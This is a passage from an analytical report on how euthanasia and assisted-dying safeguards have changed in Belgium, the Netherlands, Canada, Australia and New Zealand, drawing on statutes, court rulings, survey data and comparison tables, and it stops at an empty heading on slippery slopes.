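The Belgian Act of 28 May 2002 requires a voluntary, considered and repeated written request from a competent adult or emancipated minor. The patient must be in a hopeless medical condition and have constant, unbearable physical or mental suffering that nobody can relieve. *Towards a European End-of-Life Regulation* describes the full procedure, which applies when the patient is not expected to die soon. Two other doctors must give an opinion, one of them a psychiatrist or a specialist in the illness, and a month must pass between the written request and the death.

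Belgian psychiatric cases needed no equivalent of the Chabot ruling because the Act included the words "mental suffering" from the start. The main changes to eligibility have come from parliament. In 2014 it removed the age limit for minors who can understand the decision, but on stricter terms than for adults. The minor must be close to death and in unbearable physical pain, a psychologist or child psychiatrist must confirm the capacity to decide, and the parents must agree. Doctors have rarely used the provision, and official figures show one case in 2025. In 2020 parliament abolished the five-year expiry date on advance declarations, which let people request euthanasia in case they later become irreversibly unconscious.

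In Belgium, a single national body, the Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia, reviews euthanasia deaths. Two cases exposed weaknesses in how the law is enforced. Tine Nys, a 38-year-old woman with psychiatric problems, died by euthanasia in 2010, and the commission approved the case. Her family argued that she had not been incurably ill, because she had been diagnosed with autism only weeks earlier and nobody had treated it. In 2020 three doctors stood trial for poisoning her, and a jury in Ghent acquitted them all.

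Poisoning carries a life sentence, and at that time the charge covered every breach of the Act, from ending a life without a valid request to submitting a form late. Belgium's Constitutional Court ruled in 2022 that treating all breaches alike was unconstitutional. The Dutch evaluators have a similar concern and recommend making a breach of the due-care criteria a separate offence. A penalty this heavy may well protect patients less than a lighter one, because prosecutors and jurors hesitate to use it.

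The second case reached the European Court of Human Rights. Godelieva De Troyer, who had lived with depression for about forty years, died by euthanasia in 2012. Her son, Tom Mortier, learned of it the next day. The doctor, Wim Distelmans, also co-chaired the commission that reviewed her death. Commission members first read an anonymous form and open the part with names only if they have doubts, so Distelmans could help review his own case without the others knowing.

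In *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), the court found that neither the Belgian Act nor the way doctors had applied it to De Troyer violated the right to life. But Belgium had violated that right in how it handled the case afterwards, because the commission's procedure did not guarantee its independence and the criminal investigation took too long. The court accepted review after death in principle, provided that it is independent, since nobody outside the treatment checks the case beforehand. This safeguard had been weak since it began in 2002, so a search for erosion would miss the defect. The commission sent no cases to prosecutors in 2024, according to its own figures.

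### The death-certificate studies

Official reports cannot settle how often doctors end lives without being asked, so researchers in both countries have surveyed doctors anonymously since the 1990s.

They draw a sample of death certificates and include more of the deaths in which an end-of-life decision was likely. They then send each doctor a questionnaire about what was done, with what intention and at whose request. In Flanders a lawyer stands between doctors and researchers so that nobody can trace an answer, as *End-of-life decision-making across cancer types* explains. The Dutch questionnaire avoids the word "euthanasia". It asks whether death resulted from a drug given with the explicit purpose of hastening the end of life, and whether the patient had explicitly asked for this. A yes followed by a no counts as life-ending without explicit request. The questions that identify euthanasia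 have stayed the same since 1990. The evaluators give these results, with the first two columns as percentages of all deaths:

| Year | Dutch euthanasia | Dutch life-ending without explicit request | Share of euthanasia and assisted suicide that doctors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.7% | 0.8% | 18% |
| 1995 | 2.4% | 0.7% | 41% |
| 2001 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 54% |
| 2005 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 80% |
| 2010 | 2.8% | 0.2% | 77% |
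| 2015 | 4.5% | 0.3% | 81% |
| 2021 | 5.3% | 0.3% | 83% |

In Flanders, life-ending without explicit request fell from 3.2% to 1.5% of deaths before the 2002 Act, and was 1.8% in 2007 and 1.7% in 2013. The 2013 survey, reported in *Recent Trends in Euthanasia and Other End-of-Life Practices in Belgium* (2015), went to 6,188 doctors, of whom 60.6% replied. Euthanasia on request had reached 4.6% of deaths by 2013 (Medical Xpress, 2015).

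The Dutch figures count against the claim that legalisation causes abuse. If euthanasia on request made doctors more willing to kill patients without a request, the rate of unrequested killing should have risen as euthanasia spread. Instead, that rate fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, while euthanasia tripled as a share of deaths. The rate might have fallen even further under a ban, but that argument needs its own evidence.

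Evidence from Flanders supports a weaker conclusion. The rate has been roughly flat since the Act, which is evidence against a large rise after legalisation but doesn't show a fall. At 1.7%, the rate is also high. Cohen-Almagor (2015), in *First Do No Harm*, calls these deaths one of the most worrying aspects of Belgian practice, and the rate's stability doesn't address that concern. *End-of-life medical decisions in France* (Pennec, Monnier and colleagues, 2012) found that French doctors had given drugs to hasten death in 0.8% of deaths in 2009, when euthanasia was illegal there. Only 11 of the 38 cases in the sample followed a request.

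The Dutch series lacks a baseline from before 1984, as Lewis points out, and its newest figure is uncertain. Only 29% of doctors replied in 2021, compared with 78% in 2015, partly because privacy rules made it harder to find the right doctor. The estimate of 0.3% is based on nine deaths. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.14% to 0.57%, which is still below the 1990 rate. The low response rate could also bias the estimate in either direction.

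A more difficult problem is that doctors may have changed their methods. Chao, Boivin and colleagues (2016), in *International changes in end-of-life practices over time*, pooled 22 comparable surveys from 1990 to 2010. Life-ending without request fell by an estimated 0.65 percentage points, while the use of opioids that might shorten life rose by 15 percentage points. One explanation they offer is that doctors switched from drugs with an obvious purpose to drugs they could describe as pain relief. The other is that doctors became more willing to treat pain.

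Deep sedation until death has also grown, from 8% of Dutch deaths in 2005 to 23% in 2021. Unrequested life-ending has fallen by only half a percentage point since 1990, so the fall would be cancelled if one in thirty of the additional sedations was a disguised attempt to end life. However, no doctor in the 2021 survey said that sedation had been meant to hasten death, while 2% had said so in 2015. Some of the nine deaths counted as unrequested life-ending in 2021 may also have been ordinary symptom relief that the questionnaire misclassified. The doctors used the standard euthanasia drugs in none of the nine, and called the treatment palliative sedation in six.

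### Reporting

Dutch reporting improved most before and just after the Act took effect, rising from 18% in 1990 to 80% in 2005 (van der Heide, Onwuteaka-Philipsen and colleagues, 2007, *End-of-Life Practices in the Netherlands under the Euthanasia Act*), and has changed little since. The reason for not reporting seems to have changed. In the 1995 research that Lewis cites, doctors who did not report had often skipped a safeguard. In 2021, 20 of the 22 doctors who had not reported said they did not regard what they had done as ending a life. Doctors reported almost all deaths involving muscle relaxants or barbiturates to the committees, but did not report most of those involving morphine.

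Belgian doctors appear to report a smaller share of euthanasia cases than Dutch doctors do. Flanders has about 58,000 deaths a year, so a euthanasia rate of 4.6% in 2013 implies nearly 2,700 cases. Doctors in all of Belgium reported 1,807 that year, according to *Incidence of reported cases of euthanasia adjusted for demographic composition*. Even if all of these were in Flanders, about a third of Flemish cases would have gone unreported. As in the Netherlands, some of the doctors may not have considered the act euthanasia.

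### Growth in use and change in the rule

Dutch doctors reported 10,341 euthanasia deaths in 2025, or 6% of all deaths, according to NL Times (2026). The figure was 1,882, or 1.3%, in 2002. The 2025 total includes 174 psychiatric cases and 499 dementia cases, according to *Netherlands 2025 euthanasia report* (Schadenberg, 2026), which takes these numbers from the NL Times coverage. Schadenberg heads a group that campaigns against euthanasia. Belgium had 4,486 cases in 2025, or 4% of deaths, up from 235 in 2003. The Federal Commission counted 74 psychiatric and 77 dementia cases in the 2025 total.

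Much of this growth can be explained without any change in the rule. Populations have aged, and doctors and patients know the law better. Wels and Hamarat (2025), in *Incidence and Prevalence of Reported Euthanasia Cases in Belgium, 2002 to 2023*, attribute about a quarter of the Belgian increase to demographic change. They also report that psychiatric and cognitive cases remained stable, and infer that the safeguards appear effective. That inference goes too far, because a steady mix of diagnoses does not show that doctors applied the criteria correctly to each patient, and the data exclude deaths that doctors did not report.

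The Dutch surveys allow a better test, because since 2005 they have also counted requests that doctors did not carry out. In 2005, 5.2% of deaths followed an explicit request, and doctors granted 37% of those requests. By 2021, 8.0% of deaths followed a request, and doctors granted 67%. More than half of the growth in euthanasia as a share of deaths therefore came from doctors granting a larger share of requests. This accounts for all of the growth since 2015, because requests fell slightly over that period, from 8.4% to 8.0% of deaths.

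Many requests go ungranted only because the patient dies first, so the grant rate alone is a poor measure of strictness. Doctors' reasons for not granting requests are more informative. They judged that the criteria were not met in roughly 24% of all requests in 2005 and roughly 10% in 2021. A looser reading of the criteria could explain the fall, but so could better-informed patients, or doctors who discourage unsuitable requests before they are formally made. The surveys also miss refused patients who are still alive, a group that probably includes many with psychiatric illness. Still, these figures are the closest either country has to a measure of how strictly doctors apply the criteria, and they point towards loosening.

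Doctors estimated that euthanasia shortened life by more than six months in 3% of Dutch cases in 2010 and 19% in 2021. No criterion forbids this, but it means that a larger share of patients would lose more than six months of life if their approval were a mistake.

Dementia accounts for nearly 5% of Dutch cases and under 2% of Belgian ones. The Belgian Act allows doctors to follow an advance declaration only if the patient is irreversibly unconscious, which leaves little to interpret. Belgian doctors relied on such declarations 19 times in 2023, nine times in 2024 and six times in 2025. The Dutch clause on advance declarations uses the term "by analogy", and a court and several committees have had to decide what that covers. Attitudes and medical practice also differ between the countries, but the contrast suggests that a law's meaning drifts less when its wording is precise. A parliament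 can still vote to change such a law, as Belgium's did for minors.

The codes below compare each safeguard in 2002 with its latest known position. Dutch reporting is coded as tightened because compliance rose, although the duty itself stayed much the same. The Belgian commission is coded as held because the flaw the European court identified was there from the start.

| Safeguard | In 2002 | Later change | Who decided | Outcome |
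|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: unbearable suffering, no reasonable alternative | Open terms | More weight on the patient's own experience | Committees and doctors | Loosened |
| Netherlands: medical cause of suffering | Required | "Completed life" bill not law by May 2023 | Supreme Court, parliament | Held |
| Netherlands: request in advanced dementia | Written request valid "by analogy" | Doctors may interpret unclear wording | Supreme Court, 2020 | Loosened |
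| Netherlands: minimum age | 12 under the Act | Separate scheme for ages 1 to 12 | Government, 2024 | Loosened |
| Netherlands: independent doctor | Must see the patient | None | – | Held |
| Netherlands: reporting | 54% of cases in 2001 | 83% in 2021 | Doctors | Tightened |
| Belgium: minimum age | Adults and emancipated minors | No age limit, with stricter conditions for minors | Parliament, 2014 | Loosened |
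| Belgium: advance declaration | Only if unconscious; expires after five years | No expiry | Parliament, 2020 | Loosened |
| Belgium: extra opinion and month's wait if death is not near | Required | None | – | Held |
| Belgium: review commission | Anonymous review after death | European court found it insufficiently independent in 2022 | – | Held |

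## Assisted dying in Canada

Dutch doctors and review committees gradually widened a vague criterion. In Canada, a judge struck down a central criterion three years after Parliament wrote it, and Parliament then rewrote much of the surrounding law. Canadians call the practice medical assistance in dying, or MAID. A doctor or nurse practitioner almost always gives the drug, although patients may legally take it themselves.

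### Carter and the law of 2016

The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on assisted suicide in 1993 and unanimously reversed itself in *Carter v. Canada* in February 2015. The case takes its name from Kay Carter, who had travelled to Switzerland to die at 89 because of a painful spinal condition that was not itself fatal.

The judges relied on section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects life, liberty and security of the person. A law that limits these rights must not restrict more than its purpose requires. The ban limited liberty because it denied patients a basic decision about their own bodies. It limited the right to life because some people killed themselves early, while they still could. The court held that the ban's purpose was to stop vulnerable people from being induced to die in a moment of weakness. Because the ban also applied to people who were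 not vulnerable, it restricted more than that purpose required.

After examining the evidence from Oregon, the Netherlands and Belgium, the trial judge found that doctors could assess competence and vulnerability one patient at a time. The Supreme Court accepted this finding over the government's argument, which cited Belgium, that no safeguards could be relied on. The Court gave little weight to some controversial Belgian cases, partly because its reasons did not cover euthanasia for minors or for people with psychiatric disorders.

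The court's declaration applied to a competent adult who clearly consents and has a "grievous and irremediable" condition causing intolerable suffering. It did not require the person to be near death. The judges said they were responding to the facts of the case and were not ruling on other situations, which left room to argue about how far the right extends. In May 2016, Alberta's Court of Appeal approved an assisted death for a woman whose severe psychiatric condition was not fatal. It held that Carter neither required a terminal illness nor excluded psychiatric conditions.

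Parliament took a narrower view a month later in Bill C-14. Patients had to have a serious and incurable condition, an advanced state of irreversible decline, and intolerable suffering that nothing acceptable to them could relieve. Their natural death also had to be "reasonably foreseeable". The Senate voted to delete that requirement, and the House of Commons put it back.

The phrase set no time limit, unlike Oregon's six months, and its meaning soon drifted. In 2017 an Ontario judge held that it covered a woman in her late seventies with severe osteoarthritis, because death did not have to be imminent or caused by her condition. In British Columbia, Julia Lamb, who has a muscle-wasting disease, suspended her challenge to the law in 2019 after the government's expert indicated that she could qualify if she intended to refuse treatment for a future infection. Oregon officials gave a similar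 answer about diabetes.

### Truchon, and the appeal that never came

Jean Truchon had cerebral palsy and had lost the use of his only working limb. Nicole Gladu had post-polio syndrome. Both met every criterion except nearness to death, and they challenged that requirement in the Quebec Superior Court. Justice Christine Baudouin ruled for them in September 2019.

Her reasoning on liberty followed Carter. The requirement left Truchon and Gladu to choose between continued suffering and a lonely or violent suicide, and it excluded people who were competent, informed and under no pressure. The federal government argued that the requirement also served to affirm the equal value of every life and to prevent suicide. Baudouin held that its only purpose was the narrower one from Carter, to protect vulnerable people from being induced to die. That holding matters a great deal because excluding everyone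 who is not dying fits the government's broader purposes much better than the narrower one.

On equality, Baudouin relied on section 15 of the Charter, which bars discrimination on grounds that include physical disability. The law treated people differently based on the kind of disability they had, because it excluded those like Truchon whose condition was not killing them. Baudouin held that it also reinforced a stereotype by presuming that they were too vulnerable to decide for themselves. She found that doctors could assess each patient's vulnerability, and that the evidence did not justify excluding the whole group.

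Many disability organisations drew the opposite conclusion about equality and urged the government to appeal. They argued that the state implies disabled lives are worth less when it offers death to disabled people who are not dying but prevents the suicide of everyone else. In 2024 several of these groups challenged the wider law in court on that basis, under the same section of the Charter.

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau said during the October 2019 election campaign that his government would not appeal the ruling, and Quebec did not appeal either. A decision by one trial judge, which bound only Quebec, therefore led to a change in the law nationwide. The Supreme Court never decided whether the Charter allows a requirement that death be foreseeable.

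### What Bill C-7 removed and added

Bill C-7 became law on 17 March 2021, after Quebec judges had repeatedly extended the deadline for replacing the rule. It created two routes, which officials call Track 1 and Track 2. Track 1 is for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable, and Track 2 is for people whose natural death is not.

| Step | 2016 law | Track 1 since 2021 | Track 2 since 2021 |
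|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Only if death is foreseeable | Same people | Newly eligible |
| Witnesses to the request | Two | One, who may be a paid carer | One, who may be a paid carer |
| Minimum wait | 10 days after the signed request | None | 90 days from the start of the first assessment |
| Assessment | Two independent practitioners | Same | Same, and they must consult an expert in the condition if neither is one |
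| Alternatives | Patient must give informed consent | Same | Assessors must also offer consultations on relevant services and agree that the patient has seriously considered them |
| Consent just before death | Always | Patient can waive it in advance if likely to lose capacity | Required |

Practitioners could shorten the ten-day waiting period if death or loss of capacity was imminent, and they can shorten the 90-day period if the patient is about to lose capacity and the assessments are complete.

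The Track 2 steps are stricter than anything in the 2016 law, but they apply only to people whom that law excluded. They therefore limit the expansion of eligibility rather than strengthen the earlier safeguards. Unlike the reflection period that Parliament dropped, the 90 days are a minimum length for the assessment. Once they have passed, a patient who is approved does not have to wait any longer.

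Truchon concerned only nearness to death. No court had ordered Parliament to drop the reflection period or the second witness, or to let patients waive final consent. The government argued that most patients had thought hard before they signed, so the ten-day reflection period mainly prolonged their suffering. The case behind the waiver was that of Audrey Parker, a Nova Scotia woman with terminal cancer, who died in November 2018, earlier than she wished, because she feared losing the capacity to consent. Her case is good evidence that requiring final consent could shorten lives, at least for patients whom assessors had already approved. The evidence for removing the reflection period was weaker because, as in Oregon, it covered the harm of waiting but not the benefit.

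### The postponed expansion to mental illness

The government's version of Bill C-7 excluded people whose only condition was a mental illness. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026), a statement on how a new bill fits with the Charter, Parliament amended Bill C-7 to add a sunset clause, which would end the exclusion after two years, on 17 March 2023. It then postponed that date by one year, and later by another three, to March 2027.

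Supporters of the exclusion mostly rely on the word "irremediable". Doctors can often tell that a cancer will not respond to treatment, but are much less able to predict whether a particular patient with depression will recover. Opponents answer that assessors could refuse uncertain cases individually, as Dutch psychiatrists do, and that excluding everyone repeats the mistake Baudouin identified. A government-appointed expert panel concluded in 2022 that the existing criteria could work for mental illness if practitioners had detailed guidance. The government still sought the longer postponement in 2024, saying that provincial health systems were not ready.

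In June 2026 a joint committee of both houses recommended excluding this group indefinitely. Most of the experts it heard opposed the expansion, according to *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness* (Aiello, 2026). Three senators on the committee disagreed. Their *Dissenting Report* (Moodie, Wallin and Wells, 2026) called the committee's process "highly irregular and flawed" and asked the government to refer the question to the Supreme Court. A referral would at least produce a Supreme Court ruling, which Canada never got on foreseeable death.

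On 7 October 2026, the House voted 187 to 141 against a private member's bill to make the exclusion permanent (Schadenberg, 2026, *Canadian Parliament Defeats Bill to Ban Euthanasia of Mentally Ill People*). The vote was a weaker endorsement of expansion than that headline suggests, because the justice minister had announced minutes earlier that the government would introduce its own legislation, according to the Conservative MP Falk (2026) in *Bill C-41*.

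The result was Bill C-41, introduced on 27 October. It would delete the sunset clause, so the exclusion would last until a future Parliament repealed it. It would also stop patients with both a physical and a mental illness from using the mental illness to meet any part of the definition of a grievous and irremediable condition. The bill would allow advance requests, which let people ask to receive an assisted death after they lose the capacity to consent.

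The House approved the bill in principle on 17 November by 225 votes to 89 (Horizon's *Assisted-dying legislation advances in Parliament amid controversy over safeguards* (2026)) and sent it to the justice committee. Nearly 40 Conservatives voted for the bill. The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026) reports that some MPs, including a Liberal who had chaired a committee on assisted dying, wanted to split the bill to vote on its two subjects separately. The bill had not become law by early December. Unless it or another measure becomes law first, the exclusion will end on 17 March 2027.

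Canada's delays have kept an existing safeguard in place, whereas the EU's postponement of duties in its AI Act holds back new ones.

### Quebec's advance requests

Quebec adopted a law on advance requests in June 2023, without waiting for the federal government, and began accepting requests on 30 October 2024, according to *Bill C-41 and Advance Requests for MAiD* (Magennis and Carlson, 2026), published in a newsletter that favours wider access. An adult with a serious and incurable illness that will take away their capacity to consent, such as dementia, describes the symptoms at which they would want an assisted death. The request goes into a provincial registry.

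The federal Criminal Code still required consent at the time of death, apart from the narrow waiver in Bill C-7. Quebec's government asked Ottawa to change the Code. When Ottawa did not, the province's prosecution service told its prosecutors that charging a practitioner who had followed the Quebec law would not be in the public interest. The federal safeguard stopped operating in Quebec, though its text had not changed. Oregon also stopped enforcing a safeguard before repealing it, but that was its own residency rule rather than one written by another legislature.

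Quebec did add safeguards of its own. Patients can name a trusted person to alert clinicians when the symptoms appear, and clinicians must check the registry once they learn that a patient has lost capacity. Clinicians must also respect any sign of refusal, although they may first assess whether a gesture is a refusal or a reflex, such as a response to a needle. Magennis and Carlson (2026), in *Breaking down Bill C-41*, point out that the federal bill has no trusted person and no duty to check the registry, and they worry that clinicians would overlook valid requests. That concern is about access, because a missed request leads to a longer life rather than an unwanted death. The reflex assessment matters more for protection, because the clinician must interpret the behaviour of someone who can no longer explain it.

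Other provinces are moving in the opposite direction. Alberta passed a law in 2026 that prohibits advance requests, though it has not yet taken effect, and Saskatchewan introduced a bill in November that would do the same. Bill C-41 would allow advance requests only in provinces that choose to legislate for them.

### Deaths and who receives them

Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) has the latest national figures, which cover deaths up to the end of 2024. For earlier years, the figures for assisted deaths as a share of all deaths come from the department's previous reports, which used slightly different counts.

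| Year | Track 1 | Track 2 | Total | Track 2 share | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,461 | – | 5,461 | – | 2.0% |
| 2020 | 7,451 | 18 | 7,469 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 2021 | 9,842 | 224 | 10,066 | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 2022 | 12,730 | 469 | 13,199 | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| 2023 | 14,802 | 625 | 15,427 | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| 2024 | 15,767 | 732 | 16,499 | 4.4% | 5.1% |

The 18 Track 2 deaths in 2020 took place in Quebec, where patients could use a court exemption before Bill C-7 passed.

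Annual deaths rose by 9,030 between 2020 and 2024, and Track 2 accounted for 714 of the increase, or about 8%. The rest were Track 1 deaths, of people whose natural death assessors considered foreseeable and who could in principle have qualified under the 2016 law. The end of the reflection period may have added some Track 1 deaths. Assessors may also have interpreted "foreseeable" more broadly, but the totals don't show whether they did.

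In 2024, assessors found 26% of resolved Track 2 requests ineligible (321 of 1,233), compared with 3% on Track 1. The criteria evidently screen out some applicants, though a refused patient may apply again, and Health Canada counts each request separately.

Among patients who answered a question about disability, 61.5% on Track 2 said they had one, about twice the share on Track 1. This is largely expected, because Track 2 is for people with serious conditions that are not about to kill them. Health Canada found that recipients overall do not come disproportionately from poorer areas, but it warns that the analysis describes neighbourhoods rather than individual patients. Track 1 also makes up over 95% of cases, so an overall average would hide most differences on Track 2. Ontario's coroner compared the two groups and found that Track 2 patients were more likely to live in deprived areas.

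### What the reviewers found

Ontario's chief coroner reviews every assisted death in the province, and in January 2024 the office set up a committee of clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and others to study difficult cases. The committee advises the coroner and does not decide whether a death was lawful.

The committee's early reports described a man in his forties with inflammatory bowel disease, a history of mental illness and problems with alcohol and opioids. His assessors did not explore treatment for his addictions, and the practitioner who ended his life drove him to the place where he died. Another patient, a woman with severe sensitivity to chemicals, could not find suitable housing. Some committee members thought assessors in such cases had done too little about social needs that contributed to the suffering, while others thought the patients had met the legal criteria. Both views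 are compatible with the law, because it requires assessors to discuss services with Track 2 patients but does not require anyone to provide them.

A later report examined deaths on the day of the request or the day after, which made up roughly 5% of Ontario's Track 1 deaths in 2023. One patient was a woman in her eighties who had asked for assisted death and then told an assessor that she preferred hospice care. Her husband was exhausted from caring for her, and the hospice turned her down. A new assessor approved her urgently. The first assessor objected and asked to see her again the next day, but the provider refused, and she died that evening. Under the 2016 law, the practitioners could have skipped the ten-day wait only if they believed that she was about to die or lose capacity. One case cannot show how often speed leads to mistakes, but a waiting period gives people time to settle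 doubts like these.

Ontario's coroner's office recorded 428 possible compliance problems between 2018 and 2023, according to documents published in *The New Atlantis* in 2024 by the journalist Alexander Raikin, a critic of the law. The office dealt with most of them through informal advice to the practitioner and referred none to the police. Ontario had more than 15,000 assisted deaths in those years, so there were fewer than three possible problems per hundred deaths, and some were probably minor. Quebec's review commission has found fault with fewer than 1% of cases. Both bodies rely mainly on what practitioners report after the death, so, like the Dutch committees, they can miss problems that practitioners don't report.

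### Failing safeguards or a corrected mistake?

Critics say the law's protections gave way almost at once. Vachon (2026), in *Canada's MAiD Regime Faces a Reckoning*, writes for the Christian think tank Cardus that eligibility has broadened, safeguards have weakened and governments have "chosen expansion over restraint". Defenders answer that Carter never required anyone to be near death, so Parliament's 2016 restriction was an error that a court corrected. Whether the 2021 change counts as erosion depends largely on whether the baseline is the 2016 law or Carter. The change sharply loosened the 2016 eligibility rules, but it also restored most of the right that Parliament had narrowed after Carter.

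The record before Truchon favours the defenders. The Alberta ruling and the Senate's vote both came before the restriction took effect, so the objection was not invented later to justify expansion. But "never allowed" is too strong. In Carter, the Supreme Court expressly left other situations open, and no appeal court ruled on the restriction after Parliament enacted it, because the government chose not to appeal Truchon. That ruling forced the change only in Quebec, and extending it to the whole country was a political decision.

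The constitutional defence also covers only one of the changes. Parliament loosened the rules on witnesses, waiting and final consent by its own choice, and there the critics have a better case. They are on weaker ground when they blame the 2021 changes for the rise in deaths, as Vachon does. Growth was already 37% in 2020 and slowed every year afterwards, to 7% in 2024. (Her column gives 16,499 as the total for 2025, but that is the figure for 2024.)

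The handling of mental illness also does not fit a simple slippery slope. Parliament agreed to allow assisted dying for mental illness, but has delayed the change twice and may now cancel it, even though the reasoning in Truchon supports it. Advance requests fit the slippery-slope prediction better. The 2016 law did not permit them, but Quebec now accepts them and the federal government wants to let other provinces do the same.

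Dropping the reflection period counts as erosion under this report's definition, because nobody showed that the protection was unneeded. Ending the foreseeable-death requirement is harder to classify. Baudouin weighed expert evidence on whether individual assessment could protect people who were not dying, but Canada had almost no experience assessing such patients, so she had to rely largely on evidence from other countries and from different kinds of cases.

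The extra steps for Track 2 are coded below as tightened because they are stricter than the 2016 procedure, even though they apply only to newly eligible people. The mental-illness exclusion has been in force continuously since 2021, and is coded as deferred because Parliament has postponed its end.

| Canadian safeguard | Original rule | Position in December 2026 | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
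| Adult, capable when making the request | Required | Same | – | Held |
| Two independent assessors | Required | Same | – | Held |
| Death reasonably foreseeable | Required | No longer required | Quebec court, 2019; Parliament, 2021 | Loosened |
| Witnesses | Two | One | Parliament, 2021 | Loosened |
| Reflection period | 10 days | None if death is foreseeable | Parliament, 2021 | Loosened |
| Consent just before death | Always | Some Track 1 patients can waive it | Parliament, 2021 | Loosened |
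| Extra steps if death is not near | None, because such patients were ineligible | 90-day assessment, expertise, discussion of services | Parliament, 2021 | Tightened |
| Exclusion for mental illness alone | Due to end in March 2023 | Due to end in March 2027; bill would make it indefinite | Parliament, 2023 and 2024 | Deferred |
| No advance requests | Applied nationwide | Quebec accepts them | Quebec, 2023 | Loosened in Quebec |

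## Assisted dying in Australia and New Zealand

Legislators in Oregon, Belgium and Canada loosened laws that were already in force. In Australia and New Zealand, no legislature amended its safeguards for eight years after Victoria passed its law in 2017, but most of the later laws were less strict than Victoria's from the start. By 2023, for example, a cancer patient expected to live ten months could qualify in Queensland but not in Victoria.

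### Victoria's law

Victoria's parliament passed the Voluntary Assisted Dying Act on 29 November 2017, and it took effect on 19 June 2019, according to Okninski's *Voluntary Assisted Dying in Australia* (2023). The government repeatedly called it the "safest and most conservative in the world", as McDougall and Pratt note in *Too much safety?* (2020). *Japan should initiate the discussion on voluntary assisted dying legislation now* counts as many as 68 safeguards in the Act.

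*Barriers to connecting with the voluntary assisted dying system in Victoria, Australia* (White, Jeanneret and Willmott, 2023) sets out the main rules of Victoria's assisted-dying law. The patient must be an adult with decision-making capacity, an Australian citizen or permanent resident, and a resident of Victoria for at least 12 months. Doctors must expect an incurable illness to cause death within six months, or within 12 if it is neurodegenerative. The patient must make three requests, one in writing before two witnesses. Two specially trained doctors assess the case, and at least one must have expertise in the patient's illness. The health department must then issue a permit, which specifies whether the patient or a doctor will administer the drug. Health workers may not raise assisted dying with a patient, a rule critics call the "gag clause".

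Victoria's law was already looser than the Oregon model on two central points. It set a life expectancy limit of 12 months for neurodegenerative disease, and it let a doctor administer the drug when a patient physically could not. Jones (2025) reports in *Slippery slopes down under* that the limit was longer because death from these diseases is harder to forecast and patients may lose capacity before their last six months, and that doctors could administer the drug because a strict self-administration rule would exclude people on the basis of disability.

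### The later laws

All the other Australian states passed laws by May 2022, and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) followed in June 2024. New Zealand's parliament passed its law in 2019. The table draws on Jones and on *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025* (Aroozoo, Florence and colleagues, 2025), a briefing from Victoria's parliamentary library. For Victoria, the table gives the current rules, before the amendments due in 2027. "6/12" means six months for most illnesses and 12 for neurodegenerative ones.

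| Law | Prognosis, in months | May staff raise it? | Doctors with expertise in the illness | Minimum wait | Residency in the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 2017 | 6/12 | No | One | 9 days | Citizen or permanent resident |
| New Zealand, 2019 | 6 | No | None | None | Citizen or permanent resident |
| Western Australia, 2019 | 6/12 | Yes | None | 9 days | Citizen or permanent resident |
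| Tasmania, 2021 | 6/12, with exceptions | Yes | Both | 4 days | Three years is enough |
| South Australia, 2021 | 6/12 | No | One | 9 days | Citizen or permanent resident |
| Queensland, 2021 | 12 | Yes | None | 9 days | Three years is enough |
| New South Wales, 2022 | 6/12 | Yes | None | 5 days | Three years is enough |
| ACT, 2024 | No limit | Yes | None | None | No citizenship rule |

The ACT went furthest. Patients there must have an advanced, progressive condition that is expected to cause death, but they can qualify even if it is uncertain whether they will die within 12 months. *Nurses and Voluntary Assisted Dying* (Jeanneret and Prince, 2024) reports that the ACT was also the first Australian jurisdiction to let nurse practitioners assess eligibility. But parts of some later laws are stricter than Victoria's. New Zealand makes no exception to the six-month limit, and Tasmania requires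 both doctors to have relevant experience.

### Statutory reviews and Victoria's amendments

A statutory review clause requires a government to examine how a law is working after a set time. It can reassure doubters that someone will have to look for problems, but Jones argues that it can also become a way to expand the law. New Zealand's first review, completed by the health ministry in November 2024, recommended that health professionals be allowed to raise assisted dying and that protections be weakened for staff and institutions that object to taking part.

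Victoria's five-year review found that the scheme was "working as it was intended". The review's five recommendations covered guidance for providers, public awareness and bereavement support, the workforce, future demand, and help from the federal government. None proposed changing the Act, because assessing it was outside the review's scope. However, the review relayed many complaints about delays and barriers. The government accepted all five recommendations in February 2025 and promised to rewrite the law to improve access and bring it into line with other jurisdictions.

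Parliament passed the amendments on 18 November 2025. They take effect on 19 April 2027, according to the Victorian Department of Health's *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying*. Doctors, nurses and some other health workers will be able to raise assisted dying when they discuss end-of-life care. The prognosis limit will be 12 months for everyone, and the minimum wait will fall from nine days to five. Patients will be able to choose who administers the drug, and one permit will cover either method. Patients with a neurodegenerative disease and a prognosis of six to 12 months will no longer need a third assessment. One change makes the law stricter. Relatives of the patient and anyone who stands to benefit from the death will not be allowed to provide the service.

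The Premier of Victoria (2025) said that the amendments brought the law "in line with some other states and the ACT". This was accurate, but the comparison was selective. Victoria's ban on raising the subject of assisted dying was unusual, since only South Australia still had a similar one. But Queensland was the only other state with a 12-month prognosis limit for everyone, while four states kept a six-month limit for most illnesses. Three states also kept the nine-day wait. Victoria could therefore have cited other states as a reason to keep its existing prognosis limit and waiting period.

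If each legislature compares itself only with looser neighbours, the laws can converge on the loosest terms without anyone proposing that. Campaigners already cite the ACT as a model. Victoria's amended Act requires another review within three years of the changes taking effect, and then at least every five years. The same convergence could happen wherever rule-makers borrow from one another, as AI developers do.

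Reviews like these receive more evidence of delays than of wrongful approvals, because families can describe delays but a patient who died after subtle pressure or a wrong prognosis cannot complain. Jones points out that coercion is underreported and that no post-mortem checks the diagnosis. A review could partly correct for this by auditing a random sample of approved cases. Without a check like this, it will probably find more reasons to loosen a safeguard than to keep it.

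### Is this a slippery slope?

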